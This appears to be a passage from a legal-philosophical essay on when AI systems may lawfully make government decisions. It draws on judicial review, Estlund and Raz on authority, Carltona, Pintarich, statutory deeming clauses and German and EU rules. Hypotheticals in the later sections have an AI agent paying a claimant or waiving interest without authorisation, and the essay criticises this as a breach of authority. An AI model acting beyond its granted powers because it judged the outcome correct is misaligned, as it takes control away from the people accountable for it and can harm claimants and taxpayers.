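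They do not assume that every official with a computer has this bias. A review of 74 papers found it in many fields, but Dutch studies of simulated school staffing decisions found people no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. A claimant therefore needs evidence about the particular office. If the decision plainly missed something relevant, the claimant can win on that ground without proving why. But if everyone whom a tool marked as high risk lost their payment, the claimant would have to show that officers had stopped thinking for themselves, and the agency may not have collected or published the data needed to show this. Even complete data would be ambiguous, because officers who think for themselves also rarely depart from a tool that is usually right.

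### A rational result

A court can set aside a decision that no reasonable official could reach or that depends on reasoning that makes no sense. For example, a model might recommend cancelling Tomas's payment because his overtime will continue, while also recording that the overtime ends on Friday. A colleague or a second program could detect that contradiction before the officer signs. Courts and tribunals usually find less obvious failures afterwards, when they read the reasons.

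When AI drafts an official's reasons, they reveal less about how the official reached the decision. Sales notes that courts resist justifications that officials produce after a decision, because even an honest official may shape them to answer the challenge. Reasons that a model drafts before the official signs would not face that objection. But they might set out an argument that the official never considered, and a court would then be reviewing the rationality of the text rather than the decision.

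### The duty to inquire

An official must also take reasonable steps to gather the information the decision requires. The leading English case is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976). A newly elected council abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils, with comprehensives. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

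Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could manage reasonably well without them. Lord Diplock concluded that the minister had not informed himself adequately.

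The duty to inquire is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court in London said that the public authority decides how far to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. It does not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool. Such a duty would fill a gap, because the UK's specific safeguards for automated decisions, in force since February 2026, do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. Sales had already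 suggested that a similar duty could require an agency to examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses. The Court of Appeal came close to this in 2020, when it ruled against a Welsh police force that had not checked its facial recognition software for racial or sexual bias, but it based the ruling on a statutory equality duty.

According to Huq, Paul Craig, the author of a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the ordinary test of unreasonableness is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at stake. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, because information about a tool's reliability becomes more central as an authority relies on the tool more. The authority then has to find out more, even though the court's threshold stays the same.

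Huq's approach would work against an agency that did no testing at all. It would work less well against one that ran a small, badly designed trial and was satisfied with the results, because a reasonable authority might have been satisfied too. Craig's standard would let a court ask whether the trial was good enough. The barristers take a position between the two. They say the Home Office has a "heightened" duty in asylum cases and should measure how often the tools are inaccurate, whether they make decisions worse, whether they discriminate and whether an alternative would save as much time. They also want monitoring to continue after launch.

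### Where judicial review fits badly

A claimant who says that a model is unreliable needs technical documents and probably an expert. The claimant also normally has to bring the claim within three months, perhaps before learning how the system works. Sales adds that the courts have no formal procedure for jointly examining claims from many people affected by the same algorithm. He suggests allowing more time, requiring agencies to disclose relevant facts before a claim begins, and making them explain how the system works if there are signs of a systemic fault.

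He is more cautious about asking judges to condemn a whole system for creating too much risk of unfairness. In a 2021 case, the UK Supreme Court said that such a test gives no criterion for deciding when a risk is unacceptable, and that courts are poorly equipped to handle the statistics. A court reviewing a policy should ask whether officials can operate it lawfully, or whether it will clearly lead them to break the law in a material and identifiable number of cases. An error rate does not easily settle that question, because a tool that makes many errors may still be lawful if staff catch them.

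### When an unreliable model becomes a problem of authority

In the Home Office's pilot, 9 percent of the AI summaries of asylum interviews were inaccurate. The tool went into general use in April 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the Home Office has since checked 203 summaries and that 45 of them (22 percent) failed. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that specialists had checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. The 9 and 22 percent figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the Home Office had not explained what it meant by accuracy in the pilot.

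None of these figures shows that a particular decision was unlawful. On the barristers' reasoning, a caseworker can use a summary from a tool that fails one time in five, provided they also properly consider the whole transcript. If they read only the summary, they fail to consider the claimant's evidence whenever the summary omits something important, even if the tool is right 99 times out of 100. A high error rate affects the agency's authority mainly through how the agency responds to it. If an agency knows that a fifth of the summaries fail, or has never tried to find out, and still lets staff rely on them alone, it is hard to see how it could reasonably think staff had the information they needed. In an extreme case the error rate might be enough by itself, because a tool that does no better than a coin toss provides no evidence.

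Between those extremes, the answer depends on which errors count. Suppose the benefits office pays 1,000 people, 20 of whom earn more than the limit of $600 a week. A tool flags 40 people, including 18 of the 20. It has classified 97.6 percent of people correctly, but more than half of the people it flagged (22 of 40) are not over the limit. Williams expects that courts will have to decide which measure of accuracy suits each kind of decision. In this example, earning more than the limit is itself a condition of the power to cancel a payment, so cancelling the payment of any of those 22 people would exceed the office's authority, regardless of the tool's overall accuracy.

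It is unclear who should set the threshold. Sales thinks Parliament is best placed to give guidance but is short of time. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the British legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating regulation. The government's *AI Playbook* tells departments to be clear about how they measure accuracy. However, the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*. The barristers doubt that departments are legally bound by the Playbook as a whole.

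In practice, the agency chooses its own threshold, and a court can intervene only if the choice was irrational. But the barristers think the Home Office would have to follow any policy it adopted on AI in asylum decisions. If that policy stated a maximum error rate, how to measure it and what happens when the tool exceeds it, judges could hold the department to that figure without having to choose one themselves. However, a department that wants to use a tool has a reason to choose a lenient figure.

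### When each limit can be checked

The checks that can be made before or during a decision mostly concern records and settings. The remaining checks are made afterwards and usually require someone to read the reasons or study many decisions together.

| Limit | Before the decision | During the decision | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider what the statute requires | Whether the tool and the officer receive all the required material | Whether the officer has opened it | Whether the officer genuinely considered it |
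| Ignore what the statute forbids | Whether the inputs include forbidden matters | Whether the draft reasons mention them | Whether other data acted as a proxy |
| Have some evidence | Whether the system links its findings to documents | Whether the documents exist and contain what the draft cites | Whether they support the finding, if nobody read them at the time |
| Give a fair hearing | Whether the standard letter explains the case and the process allows a reply | Whether the notice went out and the time has passed | Whether the person had a real chance to influence the result |
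| Do not apply policy rigidly | Whether the instructions and software allow exceptions | Whether the officer has recorded a response to any request for one | Whether officers ever depart from the tool when they should |
| Reach a rational result | Whether test cases produce absurd recommendations | Whether the draft contradicts itself or the file | Whether a reasonable official could have reached the result in this way |
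| Make reasonable inquiries | Whether the agency has tested the tool for this use | Whether the officer has followed up obvious gaps in the case | Whether errors in live use should have prompted further inquiry |

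## Why being right does not give someone the right to decide

If an officer without a delegation cancels Ruth's payment, the cancellation is invalid, even though an authorised colleague would have done exactly the same. That can look perverse. The benefits office exists to pay the right people, and a rule that invalidates correct decisions seems to get in the way, more so as software becomes better at making them. The case for the rule is a short philosophical argument:

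1. Official decisions bind people who did not agree to them.
2. Binding other people requires some source of authority.
3. Knowing the right answer is not, on its own, such a source.
4. An AI system therefore does not gain power over people by being accurate, even if it is more accurate than every official.

The first premise is fairly safe. Ruth had no say in the office's terms and no other office to go to, so applying for her payment does not show that she accepted them. David Hume made a similar point against the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) discusses his example of a man who was carried aboard a ship and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying on board does not show that he has agreed to obey the captain.

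The second premise follows from the fact that official decisions can change people's rights or duties. Philosophers call the ability to do this by following a procedure "normative power", and statutory power is its legal counterpart. A thief can take Ruth's money but cannot change what she is entitled to. The benefits office claims the power to change her entitlement, so it owes her an explanation of where that power comes from.

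### From expert to boss

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which. But he denies that this gives those people the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

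Most people never consented to their government, so anyone who claims authority because of expertise needs another premise linking expertise to authority. Estlund thinks this premise must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones, though he gives no weight to objections from crazy or vicious people. Even if the pope knows God's will directly, that alone would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that the pope has this knowledge. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate at Cato Unbound, Estlund applied the same test to a proposal to give economists more votes. He thought the proposal failed because some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best.

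The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with Estlund. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he wrote that "because I know best", where it is true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would. He thought bosses could be legitimate, but that each needed a satisfactory answer to his question.

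Estlund was writing about who should make laws, and part of his argument weakens when the task is to check whether someone earns more than $600 a week. People can reasonably doubt that economists are wise, but it is harder to doubt the accuracy of a program that has read 9,990 out of 10,000 payslips correctly. His comparison with medicine still applies, because a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate even if the patient has no doubts about the surgeon's skill.

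Estlund also thinks accuracy matters. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a country could replace elections with coin tosses, since everyone would have the same zero chance of changing the outcome. He uses the jury trial as his model. A guilty verdict obliges the jailer to hold the prisoner, and an acquittal obliges everyone else to leave the defendant alone, even if the jury was wrong. Juries would not have this authority if they were no better than chance at identifying the guilty. But the authority belongs to the procedure, so a vigilante who correctly believes that an acquitted man is guilty still has no authority to punish him.

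Estlund argues that people can come under an authority without agreeing to it if refusing would be morally wrong. For example, someone who owes a friend a great deal of help may be wrong to refuse to work under the friend's direction for an afternoon, and he thinks the friend then has authority over them despite the refusal. A defender of AI could say that refusing a highly accurate benefits model is also wrong, since it exposes other people to more mistakes. That may be a good reason to support a law that puts the model to work. But it does not show that the model had any power before the law passed, just as a good argument for jury trials does not give twelve strangers the power to hold one.

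### When someone else's judgment is better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave superior judgment a larger role. Under the "normal justification thesis" in his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), one person normally has authority over another if following the first person's directives would help the second act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding alone would. People already have reason to contribute a fair share to public services, for instance, and a tax authority can help them do so by fixing the amount. Raz added that a directive replaces a person's own assessment of those reasons, because someone who reassesses them each time loses the benefit of having an authority.

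The argument for relying on an accurate model is serious. Suppose an officer is wrong in 8 cases out of 100, and a model in 2. The officer has a duty to apply the act correctly, and she would fulfil it better by following the model. If she overruled the model whenever she disagreed, she would probably bring back many of the errors it avoids.

But that is a reason for the officer to obey the model, not for Ruth to obey it. Raz's test is whether obedience would help the person who obeys. Ruth has a duty not to keep money she isn't entitled to, and an accurate model might help her work out when to report her wages or give the money back. It would take a further argument to show that the model may stop her payment.

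Critics have objected that someone can pass Raz's test without having authority. Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose clients would do better if they always followed instructions. Clients who ignore the advice may be foolish, but they have not wronged the adviser, who had no standing to demand obedience. Thomas Christiano adapts an older example in which the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George is so bad at the job that he would slow production more by taking it and following orders than by doing anything else. Obeying is therefore the best way for him to act on his own reasons, so the Nazis seem to pass the test for authority over him.

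Raz could reply that an adviser's instructions matter only to someone who wants the money, and that a power to impose duties is different from a right to rule. He also accepted that in some matters, such as choosing friends, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. In *The Problem of Authority*, he acknowledges that many readers found the theory implausibly thin. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* rejects the theory as a test of whether a democratic government is legitimate. The George example is the most damaging here, because it suggests that obeying someone's orders can produce the best results even when that person has no right to give them.

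Raz's theory also gives an unauthorised system less support than it appears to. He thought the ability to coordinate people was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. A program that nobody has adopted can't coordinate people, however good its answers are, because claimants, banks and courts have no reason to treat its output as settling anything.

### Why officials need the power in advance

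A statute settles in advance who may decide, when no one yet knows who will be right. This matters because officials who exceed their powers usually believe they are right. If being right were enough, every confident official could go ahead, and the person affected could object only by proving the answer wrong. Because the law already fixes the limits, Ines can complain about the missing notice without proving anything about her income. She can also find out beforehand who may cancel her payment and what they must do first.

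Another reason comes from democratic theory. People disagree about what justice requires, and one group of theories holds that the fair response is a process that gives everyone an equal say. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an elected assembly has authority in its own right, while the executive has authority only to carry out the assembly's decisions. When parliament required 14 days' notice, it chose to accept some delay to protect people who might have an answer. An official who skips the notice because the case looks clear, or an engineer who configures a program to skip it, replaces parliament's choice with their own.

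This reasoning is weaker where parliament has made no real choice. If an act lets an agency do whatever is "appropriate", the agency makes most of the decisions, and its officials can hardly claim to be carrying out a detailed public instruction. The theory also has limits, since its supporters generally deny that an assembly has authority to pass laws that destroy basic equality among citizens.

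Expertise is still the reason for giving someone power. Legislatures set up agencies because the agencies will know more than the legislators do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on this experience to ask when people should let AI systems help govern AI, for example by proposing the level of risk at which a developer must run full safety tests. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must say so very clearly if it wants the agency to settle a question of great importance. Courts that cannot judge a technical decision themselves can still check whether the agency gave its true reasons and considered the evidence.

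Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. An AI system could do the technical work on a risk threshold while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result, and people might keep close control of some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI. He thinks AI might eventually govern better than human agencies do, and that relying on a more capable system is not a mistake in itself. But his comparison of AI to agencies counts against giving a system power simply because it is competent. Agencies have always known more than the legislatures that created them, and the law has treated this as a reason to supervise them.

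### Does the decision-maker have to be human?

The argument so far does not require a human decision-maker. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), writing about the United States in *Regulating by Robot*, note that the law has always assumed that delegated power will go to human beings. They still think agencies can lawfully rely on machine learning, and they stress that humans choose an algorithm's goals and how to use it. In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), they conclude that government uses of AI fit well within existing legal frameworks. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, goes further and suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials are.

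Automation need not be undemocratic. If parliament sets a limit of $600 and officers misapply it in 8 cases out of 100, a program that misapplies it in 2 follows parliament's instructions more closely. But the program is still acting on someone else's authority. Coglianese and Lehr defend what an agency may do with power it already has, and they do not claim that a good algorithm has power of its own. Their reassurance about human control was also easier to give in 2017, when the typical system predicted an outcome that people had specified. A language-model agent chooses its own steps, so more of what it does needs someone's authorisation.

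In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago considers four possible justifications for a right to have a human make the decision, and rejects them all. European data protection law includes a version of this right for decisions "based solely on automated processing".

On accuracy, he argues that machine learning often makes fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic-violence cases which found that replacing judges with a machine-led process could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20 to 10 percent. On participation and dignity, he observes that a defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and that a hurried official who dislikes a claimant can be more humiliating than an impersonal program. The remaining justifications are that machines give no individual consideration or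 reasons, and that their widespread use harms society in ways that no single case reveals. He thinks people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and thinks people may eventually demand a right to decisions by machine.

Huq makes a strong case against the view that only a person can decide fairly, but he doesn't settle who has the authority to decide. He says in a footnote that he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate. A right to a well-calibrated decision concerns how well a system decides, and a system can meet that standard even if the office using it has no power to do so. A human officer without delegated power lacks authority just as an unauthorised program does.

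His article also describes how Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool in 2018 that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Residents had pressed for the change, and the people who made the choices instead found far fewer bad pipes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) helps explain such cases by separating alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right goals safely, from legitimacy, which concerns the right by which anyone sets and enforces those goals. A perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy. Abiri recommends that recognised public institutions write the rules for AI, and that people receive reasons they can understand and have a genuine way to challenge the results.

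Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that people believe power is rightful, while Estlund uses it to mean that power actually is rightful. These can differ, because people may come to trust a system that no law permits, or reject one that a parliament has properly approved. The Flint case shows that good performance may not make people accept a system, but it doesn't show that the residents were right.

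### A wrong refusal or an unauthorised payment

Suppose the act also lets the commissioner make a hardship payment, and Leila badly needs one. In one case, an officer with a delegation reads her application, underestimates how poor she is and lawfully refuses. In the other, an AI agent with access to the payment system correctly judges that she should have the money and pays her, although nobody had authorised it to. An instrumentalist, who judges institutions by their results, can object by asking why Leila should prefer the refusal.

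She shouldn't, if those are the only facts that matter to her. But in the example she knows in advance which decision is correct, and nobody in the office knows that. A tribunal can also replace the refusal, and the payment may be less secure than it looks, because an agency can sometimes reopen a decision it had no power to make, as in *Bhardwaj*.

Other people have an interest in the payment too. An agent that can pay anyone it considers deserving can also pay people who don't deserve it, and people who receive too much rarely complain. Appeals do not solve this. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal low grades that their children deserved. If flawed human reviewers give in to them, the total number of errors rises. Taxpayers and other claimants will never see Leila's file, but a limit on who can spend the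 money protects them.

The instrumentalist's case is much weaker when the decision takes something away. A creditor who breaks into a debtor's house and takes exactly the sum owed has still committed burglary. Ines is in a similar position to the debtor. Her income had passed $600, but under the act her entitlement ends only with a valid cancellation, so the office took two weeks' money that was legally hers.

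The requirement for prior legal authority should probably be strictest for debts, penalties and cancellations. The public shares the cost of a mistaken or unauthorised benefit, but an unauthorised burden falls on one person, who may be unable to afford to challenge it.

### Emergencies

Suppose a flood closes the benefits office the day before a payment run, and nobody can reach an officer with delegated authority to approve payments. A junior employee has an AI agent that can work out who is due a payment and release the money. If she waits, some people will have nothing to eat. Most people would think she should use it.

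Some philosophers hold that certain ends, such as basic security, are urgent enough to justify a state's authority whether or not its subjects consent. The employee could make a similar argument, but it would rest on urgency rather than the agent's accuracy. She would be just as justified in using last fortnight's payment list, even with more mistakes in it, if that were all she had. Her justification would also end when an authorised officer returned, and it would rarely cover cancellations, which can usually wait.

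If the office kept the agent running for months because the agent had done so well, the office would need a different argument. The philosopher John Simmons imagines a state that seizes territory from its neighbour and then governs the people there justly. He thinks governing well gives the state no right to rule them. Defenders of the urgency argument reply that real annexations bring violence and injustice, which may be what people are reacting to in his example. Even if they are right about annexation, the office can ask parliament for the power, an option that a conquered people lacks. Until the office has that power, the employee's payments remain a breach of authority, however admirable, and someone should record and review them as such.

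### A model that outperforms every official

The hardest case is a model that is consistently more accurate than the best officer in the country. If accuracy gave a model the right to decide, it would lose that right as soon as someone trained a better one. A bank whose software estimated incomes more accurately than the government's would also have the right to cancel government payments. Nobody believes this, which suggests that even people who care only about results want an identifiable institution to choose the system and answer for it.

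It also matters what the model is better at. A test can show who more often gets the right answer on whether Karl earns $450 or $640, but it cannot settle whether Tomas should keep his payment, which is a matter of discretion. *Political Authority and Expertise* makes the related point that political issues are often too complex for sufficiently robust expertise to be available. Aziz Huq himself would keep machines away from ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments.

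Even on questions of fact, someone has to notice when the model can't be relied on. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified by making up for other people's unreliability, but only if obeying the expert does not bring back much the same problem. An office that follows a model because its officers misread unusual cases will gain little if it relies on those same officers to spot the unusual cases the model gets wrong.

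Superior accuracy is still a strong reason for parliament to give a system a legal role by statute. If the office makes 10,000 decisions a year and the system would reduce errors from 8 in 100 to 2, each year of delay means 600 more wrong decisions. The office can avoid many of these in the meantime by having authorised officers use the model's findings on income while they continue to read the replies and make the decisions. The errors that remain are a real drawback of insisting on authority, and they mostly harm claimants.

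## When the law lets a machine make an official decision

Officials have established ways of delegating their powers to one another, all based on the assumption that the recipient is a person. A parliament that wants software to make decisions therefore usually has to write a new rule. These rules vary widely, and several of the best-known policies on government AI barely cover legal power.

### Delegating to a program

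Suppose the commissioner at the benefits office adds an eligibility model to the signed list of officers who may cancel payments. The entry would have no legal effect, because the act lets her authorise only officers, and a program is not an officer or, as Miller pointed out, a legal person of any kind.

Parliament could amend the act to say "officer or program", but delegates are expected to decide for themselves and answer for the result. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act provides that where a power depends on the holder's opinion or state of mind, a delegate may act on their own opinion or state of mind. That works for a deputy who has to be "satisfied" that a claimant has moved abroad, but it is hard to apply to a program, which may produce a score of 0.93 without anyone having formed an opinion.

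American courts have thought about delegation mainly in terms of accountability. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that Congress presumably allows an agency to delegate decisions to its subordinates, but not to outsiders unless a statute says so. The judges reasoned that when a decision leaves the agency, it may become less clear who is accountable for it. An AI model fits neither category well, because it runs inside the agency's systems but an outside company may have built it and may still be updating it.

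An officer can still use a program. If she reads the output, considers the case and cancels Ruth's payment, she is exercising her own delegated power, just as if she had used a pocket calculator. The difficulty arises when the payment stops without any officer having made a decision.

### Acting as the minister

British departments run mostly without formal delegations. During the Second World War, officials requisitioned a factory belonging to Carltona, a food manufacturer. The regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, which in practice meant a minister, but an assistant secretary in the ministry handled the matter and signed the letter. The company objected that the minister had never considered it.

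The Court of Appeal rejected the objection in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene said that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so responsible officials normally act for them, and that constitutionally the official's decision is the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, including for leaving an important matter to someone too junior. Under the Carltona principle, the official therefore needs no signed document and receives no separate power.

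Some of the reasons for letting officials decide on a minister's behalf also apply to software. A minister cannot read every file, the volume of work is even greater now, and the minister could answer to Parliament for a program just as for an assistant secretary. But the principle also relies on officials having duties of their own and being able to notice that an instruction is unlawful and refuse to carry it out. It also gives way when a statute requires the minister's personal attention. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally. If even a human minister can be the wrong person to decide, it would be surprising if the principle covered a program without further argument.

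A penalty can be invalid if an agency wrongly assumes that the law lets a machine impose it. In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), a British tribunal considered a fixed penalty that the tax authority had issued to a company for filing late. The statute said that an authorised "officer" could determine such a penalty, but a computer had issued this one automatically. The tribunal held that the penalty was invalid because nobody with the power to impose it had done so, not because the amount was wrong.

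Parliament responded in the Finance Act 2020, which lets the tax authority use a computer for various tasks that the law had assigned to an officer, and treats that permission as always having existed. A short section was enough to close the gap, which is reassuring. Its retrospective effect is less so, because a government that expects Parliament to fix such gaps afterwards has less reason to look for them beforehand.

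### A letter nobody meant to send

The leading Australian case concerns a computer-generated letter that was more generous than its sender intended. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to do so to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer named Celantano had authority to exercise it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Celantano wrongly believed he needed a senior officer's approval to waive more than $75,000.

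After speaking to Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano entered some details into a template, and a computer system generated and sent the letter. It said the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included estimated interest. Celantano hadn't read the letter and couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him he still owed most of the interest. It eventually agreed to waive only a small part, and he went to court, arguing that it had already used its power in his favour and could not use it again.

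All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive interest under this statute needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay the tax, but neither he nor anyone else with the power to waive the interest had reached a conclusion about waiving it.

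The majority in *Pintarich* took their test from a refugee case about a tribunal member who had signed a decision that staff had not yet sent out. Everyone in that case accepted that the member had made up his mind, and the dispute was over whether he could still change it. The majority acknowledged that the passage they took the test from addressed a different problem, but saw no reason not to apply it. They also accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such situations would not arise often.

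Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should look at whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would take the result to be a decision. Celantano had the authority, he had the request in front of him, and he meant to send a letter. He was in the same position as an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. Kerr worried that agencies could otherwise disown their letters by pointing to what an officer privately thought, which would harm people such as Pintarich and perhaps his bank.

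Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare. Australian departments already relied on automated systems for large numbers of decisions, and at least one statute, on business names, expressly let computers make decisions. He wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static."

His view is fairer to people who receive official letters, but it would not give software a power of its own, because he was holding the agency to something an authorised officer had set in motion. He gave the example of a tax demand issued by a dog catcher, which everyone may safely ignore. A language-model agent that waived someone's interest on its own initiative, through a payment system nobody had meant it to use, would be closer to the dog catcher than to Celantano.

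The court did not decide whether a fully automated system can ever make a decision without statutory permission. A person was involved, the ruling concerned one tax power, and both sides agreed that using the power required a decision. The tax office also chose not to argue that the letter was a real but invalid decision, which it might have been entitled to disregard under *Bhardwaj*.

The majority's reasoning is still awkward for automation, because it can hurt either the agency or the individual. If a program stops Ruth's payment and no officer has thought about it, she can say that nobody has cancelled it and that the office still owes her the money. But some routes to court require a "decision" to review. For that reason, Johnson and Harradine (2024), in *The adequacy of judicial review*, see poor prospects for getting an automated decision reviewed under Australia's main judicial review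 statute. The Constitution provides another route, against an "officer of the Commonwealth", but they doubt that a computer could be one, and the courts have not yet tested this. Ruth might have to sue for the missing payments or ask a court to declare that her entitlement continues.

### Treating the output as an official's decision

Australian parliaments usually give automated decisions legal force through a deeming provision, a clause that legally treats a computer's output as a named official's decision. For example, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act lets the Secretary of the department arrange for computer programs to be used, "under the Secretary's control", for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision that a program makes under such an arrangement is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

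Under the clause, there is a decision even though nobody went through a mental process, and the person who holds the power made it. Those were the two things missing in *Pintarich* and *Khan Properties*. Someone who wants to challenge the decision also knows whom to name.

A deeming clause does not relax any other limit on authority. Suppose the benefits act had one like section 6A. If the program sent Ruth's notice, waited 14 days, received no reply and stopped her payment, the commissioner would be taken to have cancelled it, probably validly. If the program stopped Ines's payment without notice, the commissioner would be taken to have cancelled it without notice, which is as unlawful as if she had done so herself. Cancelling Karl's payment would also be unlawful, because his income never reached $600. The commissioner would be responsible for both errors.

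Tomas's case is harder because the act requires someone to consider his reply and then choose whether to cancel. A program that compares his income with $600 does neither, and section 6A does not provide for treating the Secretary as having considered something. The Migration Act's version, section 495A, also covers exercising a power and complying with an obligation. But it attributes to the minister only what the program has done, so it doesn't help if the program never processed the reply. Where a power depends on an official being "satisfied" of something, a government could argue that the clause would be useless unless the program's output counted as satisfaction too. A careful drafter would settle that in the statute rather than leave it to a court.

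The phrase "under the Secretary's control" also deserves more attention now than when programs applied fixed rules. A Secretary controls a payment formula if staff wrote it, tested it and can switch it off. What control requires is less clear when a contractor updates a language model every few weeks, or when an AI agent chooses its own steps. At a minimum, the department should know which version made each decision and be able to stop the system.

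Federal drafters now expect more than section 6A contains. OPC says a new provision must set out what a system may do and must make a natural person, identified by position or title, ultimately responsible. That person is typically the minister or someone senior in the agency. A department that wants to automate discretion or an evaluative judgment should first take advice from the Attorney-General's Department, partly because Senate committees will look for such provisions. Drafters must also work out what happens when an official replaces the program's decision, such as whether the replacement is open to merits review.

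Separate drafting advice from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) notes that parliamentary committees generally expect the primary legislation to identify the decisions a system may make. It also suggests considering whether to exclude some functions, such as reviewing other decisions. That is sensible, because if one program reviewed another's decision and the same official were deemed to have made both, the review would not be independent.

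Parliament can depart from these expectations. A 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, included new powers to automate. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), told a Senate inquiry that the bill would let the scheme's chief executive automate a broad range of administrative action, including many types of decision. In a commentary, UTS (2026) accepted that humans aren't always better at deciding, but objected that the bill went beyond simple, non-discretionary decisions and wound back many protections that apply when a person decides. Parliament passed an amended version in August 2026. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says in *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026* that the amendments strengthened safeguards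 for participants.

### Germany's line at discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is the room an official sometimes has to judge whether a broad standard applies.

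Under this rule, the benefits office could not automate any cancellations. Its act uses the word "may", so even Ruth's case involves a choice, though an easy one. If the act used "must" instead, the office could automate the comparison with $600 once another provision allowed it. A lawyer can check this by reading the statute before anyone writes code, and the model's accuracy doesn't affect the answer.

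The rule has gaps. It covers only fully automatic decisions, so it does not apply if an official approves a long list of recommendations. It is also ordinary legislation, so a later statute can override it. Some of the areas with the most decisions have their own rules. For social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code permits full automation unless the case calls for an official. It does not exclude discretionary decisions, but the authority must consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automatic process would miss. That would help Tomas, who had written to explain his overtime, provided the system could recognise his letter as a reason to involve an official.

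Both approaches have merit. A ban on automating discretion is easy to understand and protects people with unusual circumstances, but whether it applies depends on how the drafter phrased the power. An office that "may" cancel payments, and has cancelled every one above $600 for twenty years, may be exercising less real discretion than an office applying a supposedly mandatory rule about "suitable" housing. The social code's test depends on the case instead of the verb, but the program may end up deciding which cases are unusual.

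### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes this as a default prohibition. Article 22 applies to companies as well as governments, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects it with an €825 million fine against Uber.

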